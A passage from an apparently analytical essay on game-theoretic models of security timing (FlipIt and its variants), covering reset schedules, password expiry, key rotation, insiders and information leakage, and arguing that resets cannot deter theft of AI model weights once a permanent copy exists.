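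In the running example, the best schedule that keeps the attacker out is unknown, but it can be only slightly better than the 50-day schedule in the table. An attacker can always ignore what it has learned and break in at random moments, which gives it control for an average of at least half the mean gap between resets per intrusion. A schedule with a mean gap above 60 days therefore can't keep out an attacker whose intrusions cost 30. At 60 days, the defender's benefit would be 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the 50-day schedule. A better schedule could help more when the costs of an intrusion and a reset are closer. If an intrusion costs 1.25 times as much as a reset, the same argument limits the defender's benefit to 0.60 for schedules that keep the attacker out, while the simulated schedule achieved 0.48.

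A defender who receives feedback might do better than one who follows any schedule fixed in advance. Van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that such a defender can always improve its benefit against a last-move attacker, but they leave the evidence for later work.

### Players that learn the timing

The attacker in these theorems knows what kind of schedule it faces when it chooses its reply. A real attacker might have to learn this during play. Van Dijk and colleagues' general-purpose *Greedy* strategy uses the time of the last reset to choose the next move that gives the best average benefit up to that move. It doesn't remove the need to learn the schedule, because it requires the exact distribution of the gaps between the defender's moves.

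Greedy finds the best reply to an exponential schedule, but it can fail against a regular one. If its first move comes so late in the interval that the control gained is worth less than the move cost, Greedy minimizes its average loss by waiting as long as possible, so it never moves again. With resets every 50 time units and a move cost of 25, this happens half the time.

Oakley and Oprea's program, QFlip, is not given the opponent's strategy at the start. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. At each tick, QFlip either moves or waits. It keeps a running score for each choice, based on the time since its own last move, the time since the opponent's last known move, or both. A move that takes control brings a reward, a wasted move brings a penalty, and waiting brings neither.

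Oakley and Oprea prove that QFlip eventually learns to move right after each of its opponent's moves if the opponent moves at equal intervals longer than QFlip's own move cost. The proof covers a version of QFlip that considers only immediate rewards, and it sets no limit on how long the learning may take.

The rest of the evidence comes from simulations, in which the program also took future rewards into account:

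- Against regular opponents, QFlip did between 5 and 50 percent better than Greedy at most move costs. With some settings it learned poorly. In one batch of 50 runs with no random exploration, 19 ended well short of the best possible benefit.
- Against exponential opponents, it came close to the best reply, but learning took much longer when moves were expensive. With an average gap of 100 ticks, it needed about 16,000 ticks at low move costs and up to 4 million at high ones.
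- Against opponents who drew their gaps from a uniform distribution, it did about 15 percent better than Greedy. It also reached a benefit of 0.76 against normally distributed gaps, where the software couldn't compute Greedy's moves for comparison.

Learning from scratch is slow at the rate real defenders reset. In the fastest case that Oakley and Oprea report for an opponent that moves at regular intervals, the opponent moved every 50 ticks and QFlip came close to the best benefit after 8,000 ticks, or 160 of the opponent's moves. At that rate, QFlip would need about 26 years against an opponent that reset every 60 days, whereas a human intruder who knew the company's policy would need only one look at the logs. Against an opponent that rebuilt a virtual machine every hour, QFlip would need about a week.

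Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, replaced the table of scores with a neural network and made the learner the defender. Their network also received last-move feedback, and it learned to outscore regular and exponential opponents. When a regular opponent moved every 3 or 4 ticks and each of the network's moves cost 4, the network learned to drop out, which is the best reply in theory. It also did better than each opponent in games with up to four players.

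All of these games were finite and divided into ticks, and the defender won ties. The defender's best reply to a regular attacker was therefore to move on the same tick as the attacker, and the worst was to move one tick earlier. The opponents in both papers' experiments followed fixed schedules. Neither paper tests what happens when an attacker and a defender learn from each other at the same time.

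### Advice for passwords, keys and virtual machines

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues turned the theory into advice for system administrators. They recommend that defenders randomise the timing of their resets if the attacker learns when they happen, and reset often enough to drive the attacker out if the resource is valuable.

Besides making their own moves easy, defenders should make the attacker's hard, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key across several servers so that a thief has to break into all of them. They should also monitor their systems closely and reveal as little as possible about their own moves, perhaps by not logging when they cleaned a machine. Pham and Cid studied a related form of feedback. *FlipThem*, a paper on games with several resources, reports that they let players test whether they control the resource before moving,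 and found that regular security assessments had positive effects.

Bowers and colleagues' main example of random timing is the password of a corporate email account. They take the cost of a reset to be 17 dollars, based on what a large beverage company paid per help-desk call in a 2004 case study. Stolen email passwords sold for between 4 and 30 dollars in 2008, according to the security company Symantec. They assume that control of the account is worth 2 dollars a day to either side and stress that the numbers are only illustrative. With these figures, a fixed 90-day reset against a last-move attacker gives the defender a benefit of −0.09. Exponential resets give the following results:

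| Price of a stolen password | Average gap between resets | Attacker steals the password | Defender's benefit per day | Attacker's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | every 35 days | $0.06 | $1.77 |
| $10 | 116 days | every 38 days | $0.14 | $1.46 |
| $18 | 66 days | every 42 days | $0.27 | $1.05 |
| $20 | 10 days | never | $0.30 | $0 |
| $30 | 15 days | never | $0.87 | $0 |

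Random timing turns the defender's small loss into a small gain, but it can't make up for how cheaply the attacker can get passwords. If a password costs the attacker 10 dollars, Theorem 6 implies that the attacker controls the account about 85 percent of the time. At 20 dollars, the defender can keep the attacker out, but only by changing the password every ten days on average, which costs 1.70 dollars a day for an account worth 2 dollars a day. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the defender also needs other measures, such as monitoring or a second proof of identity. The calculation assumes that changing a password shuts the intruder out.

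Key rotation is a more favourable case, for which the advice is to replace keys at equal intervals. Bowers and colleagues imagine a company with 10,000 keys that control access to employees' documents. Replacing a key costs 1 dollar. A stolen key costs the company 200 dollars a year but earns the thief only 4. An attack costs 10,000 dollars and can take all the keys at once, without detection in the worst case. The thief then earns 40,000 dollars a year and recovers the cost of the attack in three months. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, even a last-move attacker has no reason to try. This costs 4 dollars per key per year and prevents a loss of 200. Against an attacker without feedback, replacing the keys every six months would be enough and would cost half as much.

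Detection makes the safe interval longer. Bowers and colleagues suppose that the company moves its keys to a cloud provider, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each stolen key. They also assume that a thief who is noticed earns nothing. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then has about a 63 percent chance of getting caught. This lowers the expected income from an attack so much that the company needs to replace its keys only every 248 days, at a yearly cost of $1.47 per key.

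Bowers and colleagues give no schedule for virtual machines, but they say that staff can restore one in a couple of minutes. Resets this cheap don't change how often the defender must reset to drive the attacker out, but they let the defender afford a much wider safety margin. Suppose a reset in the running example cost 500 dollars instead of 20,000. The defender could then reset every day for 5 percent of what control is worth. A last-move attacker would stay away as long as an intrusion cost it more than 10,000 dollars, so the defender could overestimate the attacker's costs nearly thirtyfold and still be safe.

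## Whether a defender's move really restores control

In FlipIt, a reset returns the whole resource to the defender, and the attacker has to repeat the full attack to take it back. In the email-password example, this meant assuming that a new password shuts out a thief who knew the old one. Researchers have tested that assumption on real passwords, and it often fails. Several later games relax the rule in other ways, for instance by letting information leak before the reset.

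### New passwords that resemble the old ones

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) examined how easily someone with an old password could find a later one. It used more than 7,700 former accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. People often make a small change, such as raising the number at the end by one, so the researchers wrote a program that tried the most likely changes first. About five guesses at the login page were enough for 17 percent of the accounts. An attacker who has also stolen the file of scrambled passwords can test guesses without using the login page, and under those conditions the program found 41 percent of the new passwords within seconds. The sample covered only accounts with an old password that the researchers had cracked, so it probably underrepresents people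 with strong passwords.

Van Dijk and colleagues left open the version of FlipIt in which moves sometimes fail, but a simple case is easy to work out. Let q be the chance that a reset expels the intruder, and assume that each reset succeeds or fails independently of the others. An intruder without feedback arrives halfway between two resets on average and then survives (1 − q)/q of them, so an intrusion is worth

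δ0 × (1/q − 1/2)

days of control. A last-move attacker, who breaks in just after a reset, gets δ0/q. The attacker drops out if these amounts are smaller than k1. For the running example, in which an intrusion costs 30 days of control, this gives the following illustrative limits. The second and third rows use the two failure rates from the password study.

| Resets that expel the intruder | Interval that keeps out an attacker without feedback | Interval that keeps out a last-move attacker |
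|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 60 days | under 30 days |
| 83% | under 42.6 days | under 24.9 days |
| 59% | under 25.1 days | under 17.7 days |

For passwords, even these limits are too optimistic. Someone who adds 1 to the old password this quarter will probably do the same next quarter, so the failures are not independent. A thief who knew one such password could guess each new one, however often the user changed it.

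Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, found that expiry has at best a minor benefit against an attacker who knows none of the passwords and has to guess. Suppose the attacker has enough time to try every possible password once. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user switches to a new random password three times during the search, at equal intervals, each quarter of the search has a 1 in 4 chance of success, and the attacker still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Changing the password after every guess would only reduce this to 63 percent.

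The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) no longer supports making users change their passwords periodically. Its guideline SP 800-63B advised organisations against it in 2017, and the current edition, from 2025, forbids it. Organisations must still require a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

All of this concerns passwords that people make up. When a computer generates keys at random, a thief can't guess the new key from the old one, so replacing such keys regularly can still make sense. But it does not help if the intruder has left software on the machine to read each new key as it arrives.

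### Systems with several parts

A reset can remove an intruder from one machine but leave them in another. *FlipThem* extends FlipIt to several resources, which each side must take one by one, at a cost for each. It compares two rules for who controls the whole system. The attacker needs all the resources at the same time under the AND rule, but only one of them under the OR rule.

The defender can reset all resources together or each on its own schedule. The table applies *FlipThem*'s formulas for completely random moves to an invented system with three resources. Both sides move on each resource equally often on average, so the defender spends the same amount in both rows. The attacker has the same two options and uses the better one, striking all three resources together under the AND rule and separately under the OR rule.

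| Defender resets the resources | Attacker in control, AND rule | Attacker in control, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 25% | 88% |
| Together | 50% | 75% |

Under the AND rule, the defender needs to hold only one resource to keep the attacker from controlling the system. Separate resets are better here because they interrupt the attacker three times as often. Under the OR rule, the system is safe only when all three resources are clean at once. Separate resets rarely achieve this, because an attacker expelled from one resource may still hold another.

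*FlipThem* recommends that defenders replace cryptographic keys at different times if a thief needs all of them, and at the same time if a thief needs only one. If a thief needs only one key and some keys cost much more to replace than others, the defender should replace the expensive keys less often, but always at the same time as the cheaper ones.

An attacker can also do better than striking everything together or separately. For two resources under the AND rule, *FlipThem* computes the best attack against a given defence. In one example, the defender resets both resources at random times. The best attack repeats a cycle of 20 time steps, taking the cheaper resource near the middle and both resources at the end, for a benefit of 0.265. If the defender instead resets at regular intervals with the same average rates, the benefit falls to 0.047. Regular resets therefore keep their advantage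 against attackers who can't see them.

Finding a stable pair of strategies is harder in *FlipThem*'s game than in FlipIt. When the paper's algorithm let the two sides improve their strategies in turn, they usually ended up repeating a cycle of strategies, which suggests that there may be no equilibrium.

Many real systems fall between AND and OR, because an attacker needs several of the resources but not all of them. *Threshold FlipThem* models this case and helps the defender choose the number needed so that no attack is worthwhile. A developer who split model weights into shares on separate machines would similarly have to choose how many shares are needed to reconstruct them.

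### Checking before resetting

At equilibrium in the running example, fourteen resets out of fifteen find no intruder. Pham and Cid (2012), in *Are We Compromised?*, add a cheaper option: a player can pay to check who is in control, and move only if it is the other side. If a check costs u0 and the defender checks at a rate α0 that is at least as high as the attacker's, the defender's benefit is

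β0 = 1 − α1/(2 × α0) − u0 × α0 − k0 × α1

The defender now pays for a reset only once per intrusion, and the price of a check takes over the role that the price of a reset had before. Pham and Cid show when the change is worthwhile:

- If a check costs at most a quarter as much as a reset, checking first is always at least as good as resetting blindly.
- If a check costs as much as a reset or more, blind resets are always at least as good.
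- In between, the defender should check first only if the attacker's rate is no higher than 2 × (√k0 − √u0)²/k0².

Suppose a check costs the defender in the running example 5,000 dollars, or half a day of control. Against an attacker who breaks in every 900 days, the defender does best to check every 30 days. This cuts an intruder's average stay from 30 days to 15 and raises the defender's benefit from 0.93 to 0.96. But at that rate an intrusion earns the attacker only half of what it costs, so the attacker would drop out. A defender who can commit in advance can keep the attacker away by checking only slightly more often than once every 60 days. It then never pays for a reset, and its benefit is 0.99.

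Without such a commitment, the two sides may not settle on fixed rates. Pham and Cid prove that if both sides check before they move, at least one of them will want to change its rate, whatever pair of fixed rates they choose. They advise defenders to track how often attacks occur and adjust their own rate.

They also let the defender strengthen the system each time it regains control, so that the next intrusion takes more resources than the last. An attacker who needs more resources each time eventually gives up. In FlipIt, an intrusion always takes the same resources, even if the defender has just learned how the intruder got in.

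A check in this game is always accurate. Real intruders hide, so a real check can miss them. A check that sometimes misses an intruder has the same effect as a reset that sometimes fails, so the limits in the password table also apply to checks, with q as the chance that a check finds the intruder.

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, studied how long intruders go unnoticed, using a public database of security breaches that contained 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software. Only 150 of the records gave an exact time between the break-in and its discovery. That time averaged 198 days and ranged from 10 hours to 6 years. The victims discovered about a third of these break-ins within 60 days. These figures don't measure how well a deliberate search works, since many of the victims may not have been looking. The database also leaves out intruders who were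 never found.

Even fewer records gave the time it took for data to leave the victim's systems. There were five, with times of two days, two days, one week, two weeks and two months. Four of these also had a definite discovery time, and in all four the data left first:

| Data left after | Victim discovered the break-in after |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
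| 2 months | 1 year |

Four cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens. In all four, a reset on the day of discovery would have given the victims back their systems but not their data.

### Information that leaks before the reset

Two games are meant to account for such losses. In both, the attacker gathers information while it has access, and the question is what happens to that information after a reset.

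*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) replaces the sudden takeover of FlipIt with a gradual one. The attacker starts right after each of the defender's resets and needs a random amount of time to compromise the system completely. Until then, it gets part of the full benefit, in proportion to how much of the system it controls or how much information it has gathered. The defender resets at equal intervals and can't see the attacker. The attacker can see the resets, partly because they cut off its access and partly because companies such as Microsoft and Oracle release security updates on a regular schedule.

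A reset in *FlipLeakage* may also be incomplete, with the attacker keeping the same fraction of its earlier control after every reset. If the fraction is 0, the attacker starts again from nothing, and if it is 1, the reset has no effect. The fraction can represent machines that the defender failed to clean, or knowledge of the system that makes the next attack faster.

The table illustrates how much this fraction matters when the attacker's control grows steadily and would go from nothing to complete in 20 days. It gives the attacker's long-run income as a share of what permanent full control would bring.

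| Defender resets every | Attacker keeps nothing | Attacker keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 83% | 96% |
| 20 days | 50% | 88% |
| 10 days | 25% | 75% |

Resetting every 10 days instead of every 60 increases the defender's spending sixfold. This takes away most of the attacker's income if resets are complete, but only about a fifth if each reset leaves the attacker with half of what it had. A defender whose resets are incomplete may gain more from making them thorough than from making them more frequent.

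In their numerical examples, Farhang and Grossklags find that the defender should reset more often when the attacker can compromise the system quickly, and less often when resets are expensive.

A reset cannot undo a leak. In the game, the attacker keeps the income it has already earned and may have a head start next time, but the leaked information earns nothing further by itself. After a reset, the attacker's income drops to match the level of control it has kept, which is zero if the reset was complete. The attacker also keeps past income in FlipIt, so the new elements are the gradual takeover and the head start.

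The other game concerns cloud computing, where several customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. An attacker can rent virtual machines, hoping that one lands on the same computer as the victim's. The attacker can then pick up secrets such as cryptographic keys from the traces that the victim's programs leave in the shared hardware. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (Anwar, Atia and Guirguis, 2018) studies how often the cloud provider should move the victim's machine to another computer. The attacker chooses how many machines to rent, and its gain from each stay depends only on how long it shares a computer with the victim.

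In the main version of the game, the gain grows steadily with time and the attacker finds the victim again after a random wait. Let λ be the attacker's rate of success, so that the average wait is 1/λ. If the provider moves the machine every δ0 days, the share of time that the machine spends away from the attacker is

(1 − e^(−λ × δ0))/(λ × δ0)

In one example that Anwar and colleagues solve, at equilibrium the provider moves the machine every 1.27 time units and the attacker finds it at a rate of 0.61. By the formula, the attacker is then next to the victim about 30 percent of the time.

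Against a very aggressive attacker, the provider does best not to move the machine at all. Each move brings at most 1/λ days of safety on average, so it wastes money if it costs more than those days are worth. In the running example, if intruders came back within a day of each reset, on average, and each reset cost the equivalent of 2 days of control, the defender would lose by resetting.

In this game, the attacker's gain restarts from zero every time the provider moves the machine. A second day next to the same victim is worth as much as the first, even if the attacker only reads the same file again. The provider also changes the system's credentials on a fixed date. Anwar and colleagues assume that the attacker can't benefit from the leak after this date, and the game starts over. If an attack costs more than it could earn by that date, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker stays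 away and the provider never moves the machine before it.

The assumption that a defender's move restores control is reasonable if the stolen secret is a password or key that only gives access to something, but not if it is a customer list, a design or other information that is valuable in itself. Anwar and colleagues come close to addressing this when they add a detection system to the game. An attacker who is caught incurs a penalty but keeps the gain from data leaked before then. However, neither game includes a theft that keeps benefiting the attacker after every later reset.

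### Insiders who stay after a reset

Replacing every password and rebuilding every machine does not stop an employee with authorized access from leaking the weights. *BG-FlipIn* adds such an insider to FlipIt and distinguishes three types. A malicious insider steals for their own benefit, a corrupt one takes payment from the attacker, and an inadvertent one leaks by mistake, such as by clicking a link in a fraudulent email. The defender may not know which type of insider it has.

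All three reduce what the defender gets from being in control. If the insider takes or leaks a share s, the defender's benefit becomes

β0 = (1 − s) × γ0 − k0 × α0

If an insider takes a share s of the value, no reset rate can raise the defender's benefit above 1 − s. With a corrupt or inadvertent insider, and intrusions that cost more than 1/(1 − s) times as much as resets, the defender's equilibrium benefit is 1 − s − k0/k1, where k0 is the cost of a reset and k1 the cost of an intrusion. In the running example, an insider who takes a tenth of the value lowers the benefit from 0.93 to 0.83. The defender still resets every 60 days, but the attacker breaks in every 810 days instead of every 900. Because the insider takes a share, a day of regained control is worth less to the defender, so 60-day resets are worth their cost only if intrusions are more frequent.

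*BG-FlipIn* finds that, within a certain range of costs, a defender can end up better off when its resets become more expensive, because a malicious insider responds to incentives. The insider steals a share of what the defender controls, and each theft has a cost. When resets are expensive, the defender is in control for less of the time, so there is less to steal, and the insider may decide that stealing isn't worthwhile. This result depends on the insider knowing the costs and calculating correctly, so it gives defenders little reason to make resets expensive on purpose.

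The insider's share in *BG-FlipIn* is a running loss that ends when the insider stops. If an employee copied a valuable file on their last day, the formula would omit the loss that remained after they left.

### New keys and old messages

Encryption keys are the clearest example of what a reset can and can't restore. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* uses key replacement as an example of its game. In that game, the attacker earns a fixed amount for each day it holds a working key, and a new key ends this income at once, even if an attack is still in progress. This is correct for messages sent after the change. But an attacker who recorded earlier encrypted messages can still read them with the old key, and the defender can't prevent this.

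Recorded messages also change how often the defender should replace the key. An attacker might record all of a company's encrypted messages and steal the key at a random moment. If the key can decrypt everything sent since the last replacement, the attacker can read a whole interval of messages whenever the theft happens, instead of half an interval on average. If a day's messages are worth as much as a day of control in the running example, the defender has to replace the key more often than every 30 days, instead of every 60, to make theft unprofitable. This is the same limit as for a last-move attacker, even though the thief knows nothing about the schedule. Like the other figures in the example, the 30-day limit is only an illustration.

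Replacing keys frequently limits how much a thief can read with any one key, provided the company doesn't keep the old keys where the thief can find them. Companies often keep them because they need them to read their own archives. A thief who reaches the stored keys can open every recording at once, however often the company has changed its keys.

Some systems avoid most of this problem by using a new temporary key for each connection and deleting it afterwards. Someone who later steals the long-term key then can't use it to read recorded connections, a property called *forward secrecy*. The 2018 version of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, dropped an older way of setting up connections that lacked forward secrecy.

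Forward secrecy protects messages in transit, but stored files need a key that lasts as long as they do. A company can re-encrypt its files with a new key, but a thief who has already taken the encrypted files and the old key can still read the stolen copies.

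## Why a permanent copy defeats the model

A thief who has copied model weights still has them after a reset, just as a thief with old encrypted files and the old key can still read the files. Van Dijk and colleagues excluded such a "one-time mission" from FlipIt, although one of the attacks that inspired the game was arguably of this kind. The intruders who broke into RSA in 2011 reportedly wanted military secrets or intellectual property from RSA's customers, which they would need to steal only once.

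### Four premises that weights break

In FlipIt, only the defender or the attacker controls the resource at any moment, so their shares of the time add up to 1. Later versions keep this rule. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) gives exclusive control to whoever moved last, and *BG-FlipIn* doesn't allow partial control of the resource. But after a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can still run the model, sell access to it and train it further, while the thief runs the same model elsewhere. Both sides have full use of it, so their shares add up to 2.

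After a theft, the developer is no longer the only one with the model, and the resulting harm may have little to do with what the thief gains. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) describes a scenario in which an American company wants to pause work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. This could end in a loss of control over AI that harms everyone, including the thief. In FlipIt, by contrast, the defender loses exactly as much time in control as the attacker gains.

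The premise fails even if control is defined as sole possession of the weights. After a theft, neither the developer nor the thief has control, because both have the weights, and no reset can restore the developer's sole possession.

In FlipIt, each side also gains in proportion to the time it controls the resource. An intruder expelled within a minute gains almost nothing, so frequent resets can make intrusions unprofitable. With model weights, the attacker gains by completing a copy. If copying is fast enough, an intruder who stays for one minute may gain as much as one who stays for a year.

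*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) comes closer to this, though it models data theft in general. The attacker starts hidden in a company's network and chooses a route out and the number of rounds over which to send a fixed amount of data. An alert on that route ends the theft, but the attacker is still rewarded for the data already sent. Time spent in the network earns nothing in itself. When the amount of data increases, the attacker's reward at equilibrium hardly changes, but the typical duration of the theft rises from 40 or 50 rounds to around 300, because a slower flow sets off fewer alerts. This attacker earns something for every piece of data, whereas half of a set of weights may be nearly useless. For weights, the gain is closer to a single jump from nothing to V, the value of a complete copy.

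The model's most important premise is that a reset restores the earlier state. Farhang and Grossklags describe the defender's move as a reset to a "known safe state". *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016), which models the timing of security updates as a game, assumes that the defender recaptures the resource as soon as it moves, because updating a password or key usually takes much less time than breaking in. This assumption suits passwords and keys, which work only while some system accepts them, but weights work on any sufficiently powerful computer. A thief who has them gains, in RAND's words, "the ability to exploit them for their own use".

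According to Van Dijk and colleagues, key rotation aims to limit how long a theft does damage. A key stolen in one *epoch*, the period between one key and the next, should not endanger the keys of other epochs. Resets don't change a model's weights, so if the developer is still using the same model in June, a thief who copied it in March has the June version as well. Wasil and colleagues observe that stolen weights cannot be "unreleased" and that a government would have few options left, perhaps only an international agreement with everyone who had them. They conclude that governments should put most of their effort into preventing such thefts.

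In FlipIt, whoever moved last has control, so a defender can regain it with a reset. A reset can't restore the secrecy of weights, which is lost the first time the attacker moves.

In *FlipLeakage*, an attacker keeps a fraction of its control after each reset. A single fraction can't represent a reset that removes the attacker's foothold but leaves it with a copy of the weights. If the fraction is 0, the attacker loses both, and if it is 1, the attacker keeps both. A game about weights has to track who controls the machine separately from whether a copy exists elsewhere.

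The last premise is that a defender learns at each reset whether an intruder was in control, as happens with the button and the light. It is the least important of the four, because the best reset rates don't depend on it.

A developer that resets a machine holding weights may find malicious software, which shows that somebody got in but not whether they took a copy. A clean machine proves little, because a thief who has finished copying has no reason to stay and may have removed all traces. The paid checks that Pham and Cid added to the game have the same weakness, because they show only who is in control now. The developer might find evidence of the theft in its network records. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, suggest that hidden marks in the weights could also help a developer identify a stolen model. Without such evidence, a developer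 could spend years protecting weights that have already been stolen.

### The game with an instantaneous copy

Consider a modified version of FlipIt in which the attacker's first intrusion gives it control of the machine and immediately produces a permanent copy of the weights. Later intrusions yield the same weights, so they add control but no further value from copying. This version of the game, its formulas and all figures calculated from them are illustrations and don't come from a published source.

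At equilibrium in the running example, with resets every 60 days and intrusions every 900, the attacker controls the machine only 1/30 of the time. However, the attacker chooses the day of its first intrusion at random from the first 900 days. On average, therefore, the weights are gone by day 450, and they are certainly gone by day 900. The chance that they are still secret after t days is

1 − t/δ1

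for any t up to δ1, the attacker's interval of 900 days. It is 59 percent after one year and 19 percent after two.

More frequent resets don't change these dates if the attacker keeps breaking in at the same rate:

| Defender resets every | Attacker controls the machine | Defender spends on resets | Average day of the theft | Latest day of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 days | 33% of the time | $33 a day | 450 | 900 |
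| 60 days | 3.3% of the time | $333 a day | 450 | 900 |
| 6 days | 0.33% of the time | $3,333 a day | 450 | 900 |

Resetting ten times as often reduces the attacker's time in control to a tenth, but the weights stay secret for just as long. For a defender who cares only about keeping them secret, the best reset rate is therefore zero. If each day of secrecy is worth s, the defender's expected total over a long period of H days is

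s × δ1/2 − k0 × α0 × H

The reset rate α0 appears only in the cost. Resets can still be worthwhile because they limit the time an intruder with control of the machine has to sabotage the model or read customers' data. The earlier results about reset rates still apply to that part of the problem.

Resetting at random times keeps the weights secret no better than resetting on a regular schedule, although it spared the defender large losses in the original game. A last-move attacker has to make a move to learn when the defender last reset, and its first move already gives it the copy, so it has no use for the information by then.

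The date of the theft depends on how often attackers break in. If the attacker broke in half as often, the weights would stay secret for 900 days on average instead of 450. If ten attackers each independently broke in every 900 days, the first theft would come after about 82 days on average. A developer can therefore postpone the theft by making intrusions rarer, for example by fixing the weaknesses that let attackers in.

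### What still deters a thief

So far, the attacker's rate has been fixed, but an attacker can also respond to the defender's choices. In the original game, the attacker drops out if the defender resets more often than once every 60 days.

An attacker who wants only the copy makes a different calculation. A single intrusion brings V and costs k1, for a total gain of

V − k1

The attacker stays out only if V is below k1. The defender's reset interval doesn't appear in this condition, so no schedule can make a profitable theft unprofitable. If V is above k1, an attacker who wants the copy also has no reason to wait and would break in as soon as it could. The 450-day average in the table is for an attacker who chose its rate for the sake of control.

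In the running example, the condition holds only if the copy is worth less than 300,000 dollars to the thief. Copies of many models would be worth more. GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars to train. If a copy were worth one percent of that to a thief, V would be 780,000 dollars, or 78 days of control, compared with an intrusion cost of 30 days.

Attackers may want the machine as well as the weights. In that case, resets still have some influence, but only if the copy alone is not worth the cost of the intrusion. Without feedback, the attacker's first intrusion brings the copy and half a reset interval of control on average. To keep such an attacker out, the defender needs

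δ0 < 2 × (k1 − V)

For the running example, this gives the following limits:

| Value of a copy to the attacker | Reset interval that keeps the attacker out | Share of the value of control spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | under 60 days | at least 3.3% |
| $150,000 (15 days of control) | under 30 days | at least 6.7% |
| $250,000 (25 days) | under 10 days | at least 20% |
| $290,000 (29 days) | under 2 days | at least 100% |
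| $300,000 or more | none | |

The top row shows the original game. As the value of the copy approaches the cost of an intrusion, the defender has to reset so often that deterrence costs more than the machine is worth. Once the copy's value equals the cost of an intrusion, no reset schedule deters the attacker.

A defender can also deter an attacker by putting more barriers around the weights, which makes an intrusion more expensive, or by making the weights harder to use outside its own systems, which makes a copy less valuable. A third way is to make an intrusion less likely to succeed. If an intrusion produces a usable copy with probability p, the attacker stays out when p × V is below k1.

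The condition has to hold for every potential thief, since one successful theft is enough. A criminal group might value the weights at their sale price. A government seeking a military or technological advantage might value them far more and might also find intrusions easier, so a defence that deters the criminals may not deter the government.

### Why a long-run average can't measure the loss

The condition V < k1 compares two totals, but FlipIt uses a long-run average, under which the condition no longer holds. The average works well while both sides keep moving. If an attacker breaks in every 900 days, and each break-in has a cost equal to 30 days of control, the average cost is 1/30 of a day's control per day for as long as the game lasts. If the attacker breaks in only once, the average cost per day is 1/30 over 900 days and 1/300 over 9,000 days, and it approaches zero as the game continues,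 however high the original cost was.

If the copy is worth a single lump sum, such as its sale price, that sum also averages to zero over time. The attacker's benefit is then zero, however much the theft gained or lost. Dropping out also gives a benefit of zero, so the two choices score the same on this measure.

If the copy instead brings a steady income of v per day, starting with the theft on day t1, the attacker's average up to day t is

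(v × (t − t1) − k1)/t

This approaches v as t grows, so any positive income makes the theft better than dropping out, no matter what the intrusion costs. Suppose the copy earns 100 dollars a day, so that v is 0.01, and the intrusion costs 300 million dollars instead of 300,000. The thief would need about 8,200 years to recover the cost. By FlipIt's measure, the thief's benefit would still be 0.01, and it should go ahead.

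The same problem affects the defender. It gains only the days of secrecy before the theft, and any finite number of days adds nothing to a long-run average. Losing the weights on the first day therefore counts the same as losing them after a century. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019), in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, make a similar point about the original game, where the defender starts in control and keeps it until somebody moves. Without discounting, this head start is worth nothing if a move eventually comes.

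Adding up gains and costs solves the problem when the copy is worth a lump sum, but not when it brings in income forever, because the total income is then infinite and exceeds any cost. One remedy is to stop counting at a fixed date, such as the end of the model's useful life. The other is discounting, which van Dijk and colleagues left out because averages are simpler when at least one side plays without feedback.

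With a discount rate of r per day, a permanent income of v per day is worth

V = v/r

Discounted at 10 percent a year, the income of 100 dollars a day is worth 365,000 dollars. A thief would pay 300,000 dollars for it but not 300 million, so comparing V with k1 makes sense again.

Merlevede and colleagues prove a closely related result for FlipIt with discounting. Resets do take back control in their game, but if the defender never resets, the attacker's first move gives it permanent control, which is worth the same as a permanent copy that earns as much as control does. Permanent control is worth 1/r, where r is the discount rate, and an attacker who moves periodically or at exponentially distributed intervals stays out only if a move costs at least that much. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the threshold in the running example would be 36.5 million dollars, over a hundred times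 the assumed cost of an intrusion.

Their proof also shows why the date of the move doesn't matter. Waiting reduces the present value of the cost and the gain by the same factor, so a move that isn't worthwhile today won't be worthwhile next year. They also show that an attacker who stays out when the defender never resets has no reason to enter when the defender does. The reverse isn't always true in their game, because resets may deter an attacker who would otherwise play. But resets don't deter an attacker who wants only the weights and can keep a permanent copy.

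Discounting also makes a later theft count as a smaller loss. If the theft happens at a random time in the first 900 days, a 10 percent discount rate reduces the defender's expected loss by about 11 percent compared with a theft on the first day. If the attacker breaks in only a fifth as often, the reduction rises to about 43 percent. More frequent resets would not change either figure.

Some kinds of discounting don't solve the problem. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* reports that all the results for FlipIt without discounting carry over to the discounting behaviour that researchers most commonly observe. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, the value of a gain falls quickly with delay at first, then more and more slowly. For example, a gain t days away might count for 1/(1 + t/100) of the same gain today. With these weights, a permanent income still adds up to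 an infinite total, so no finite cost would deter the thief. V and k1 can be meaningfully compared only if the value of future gains falls fast enough for the total to be finite.

### Who has made this argument before

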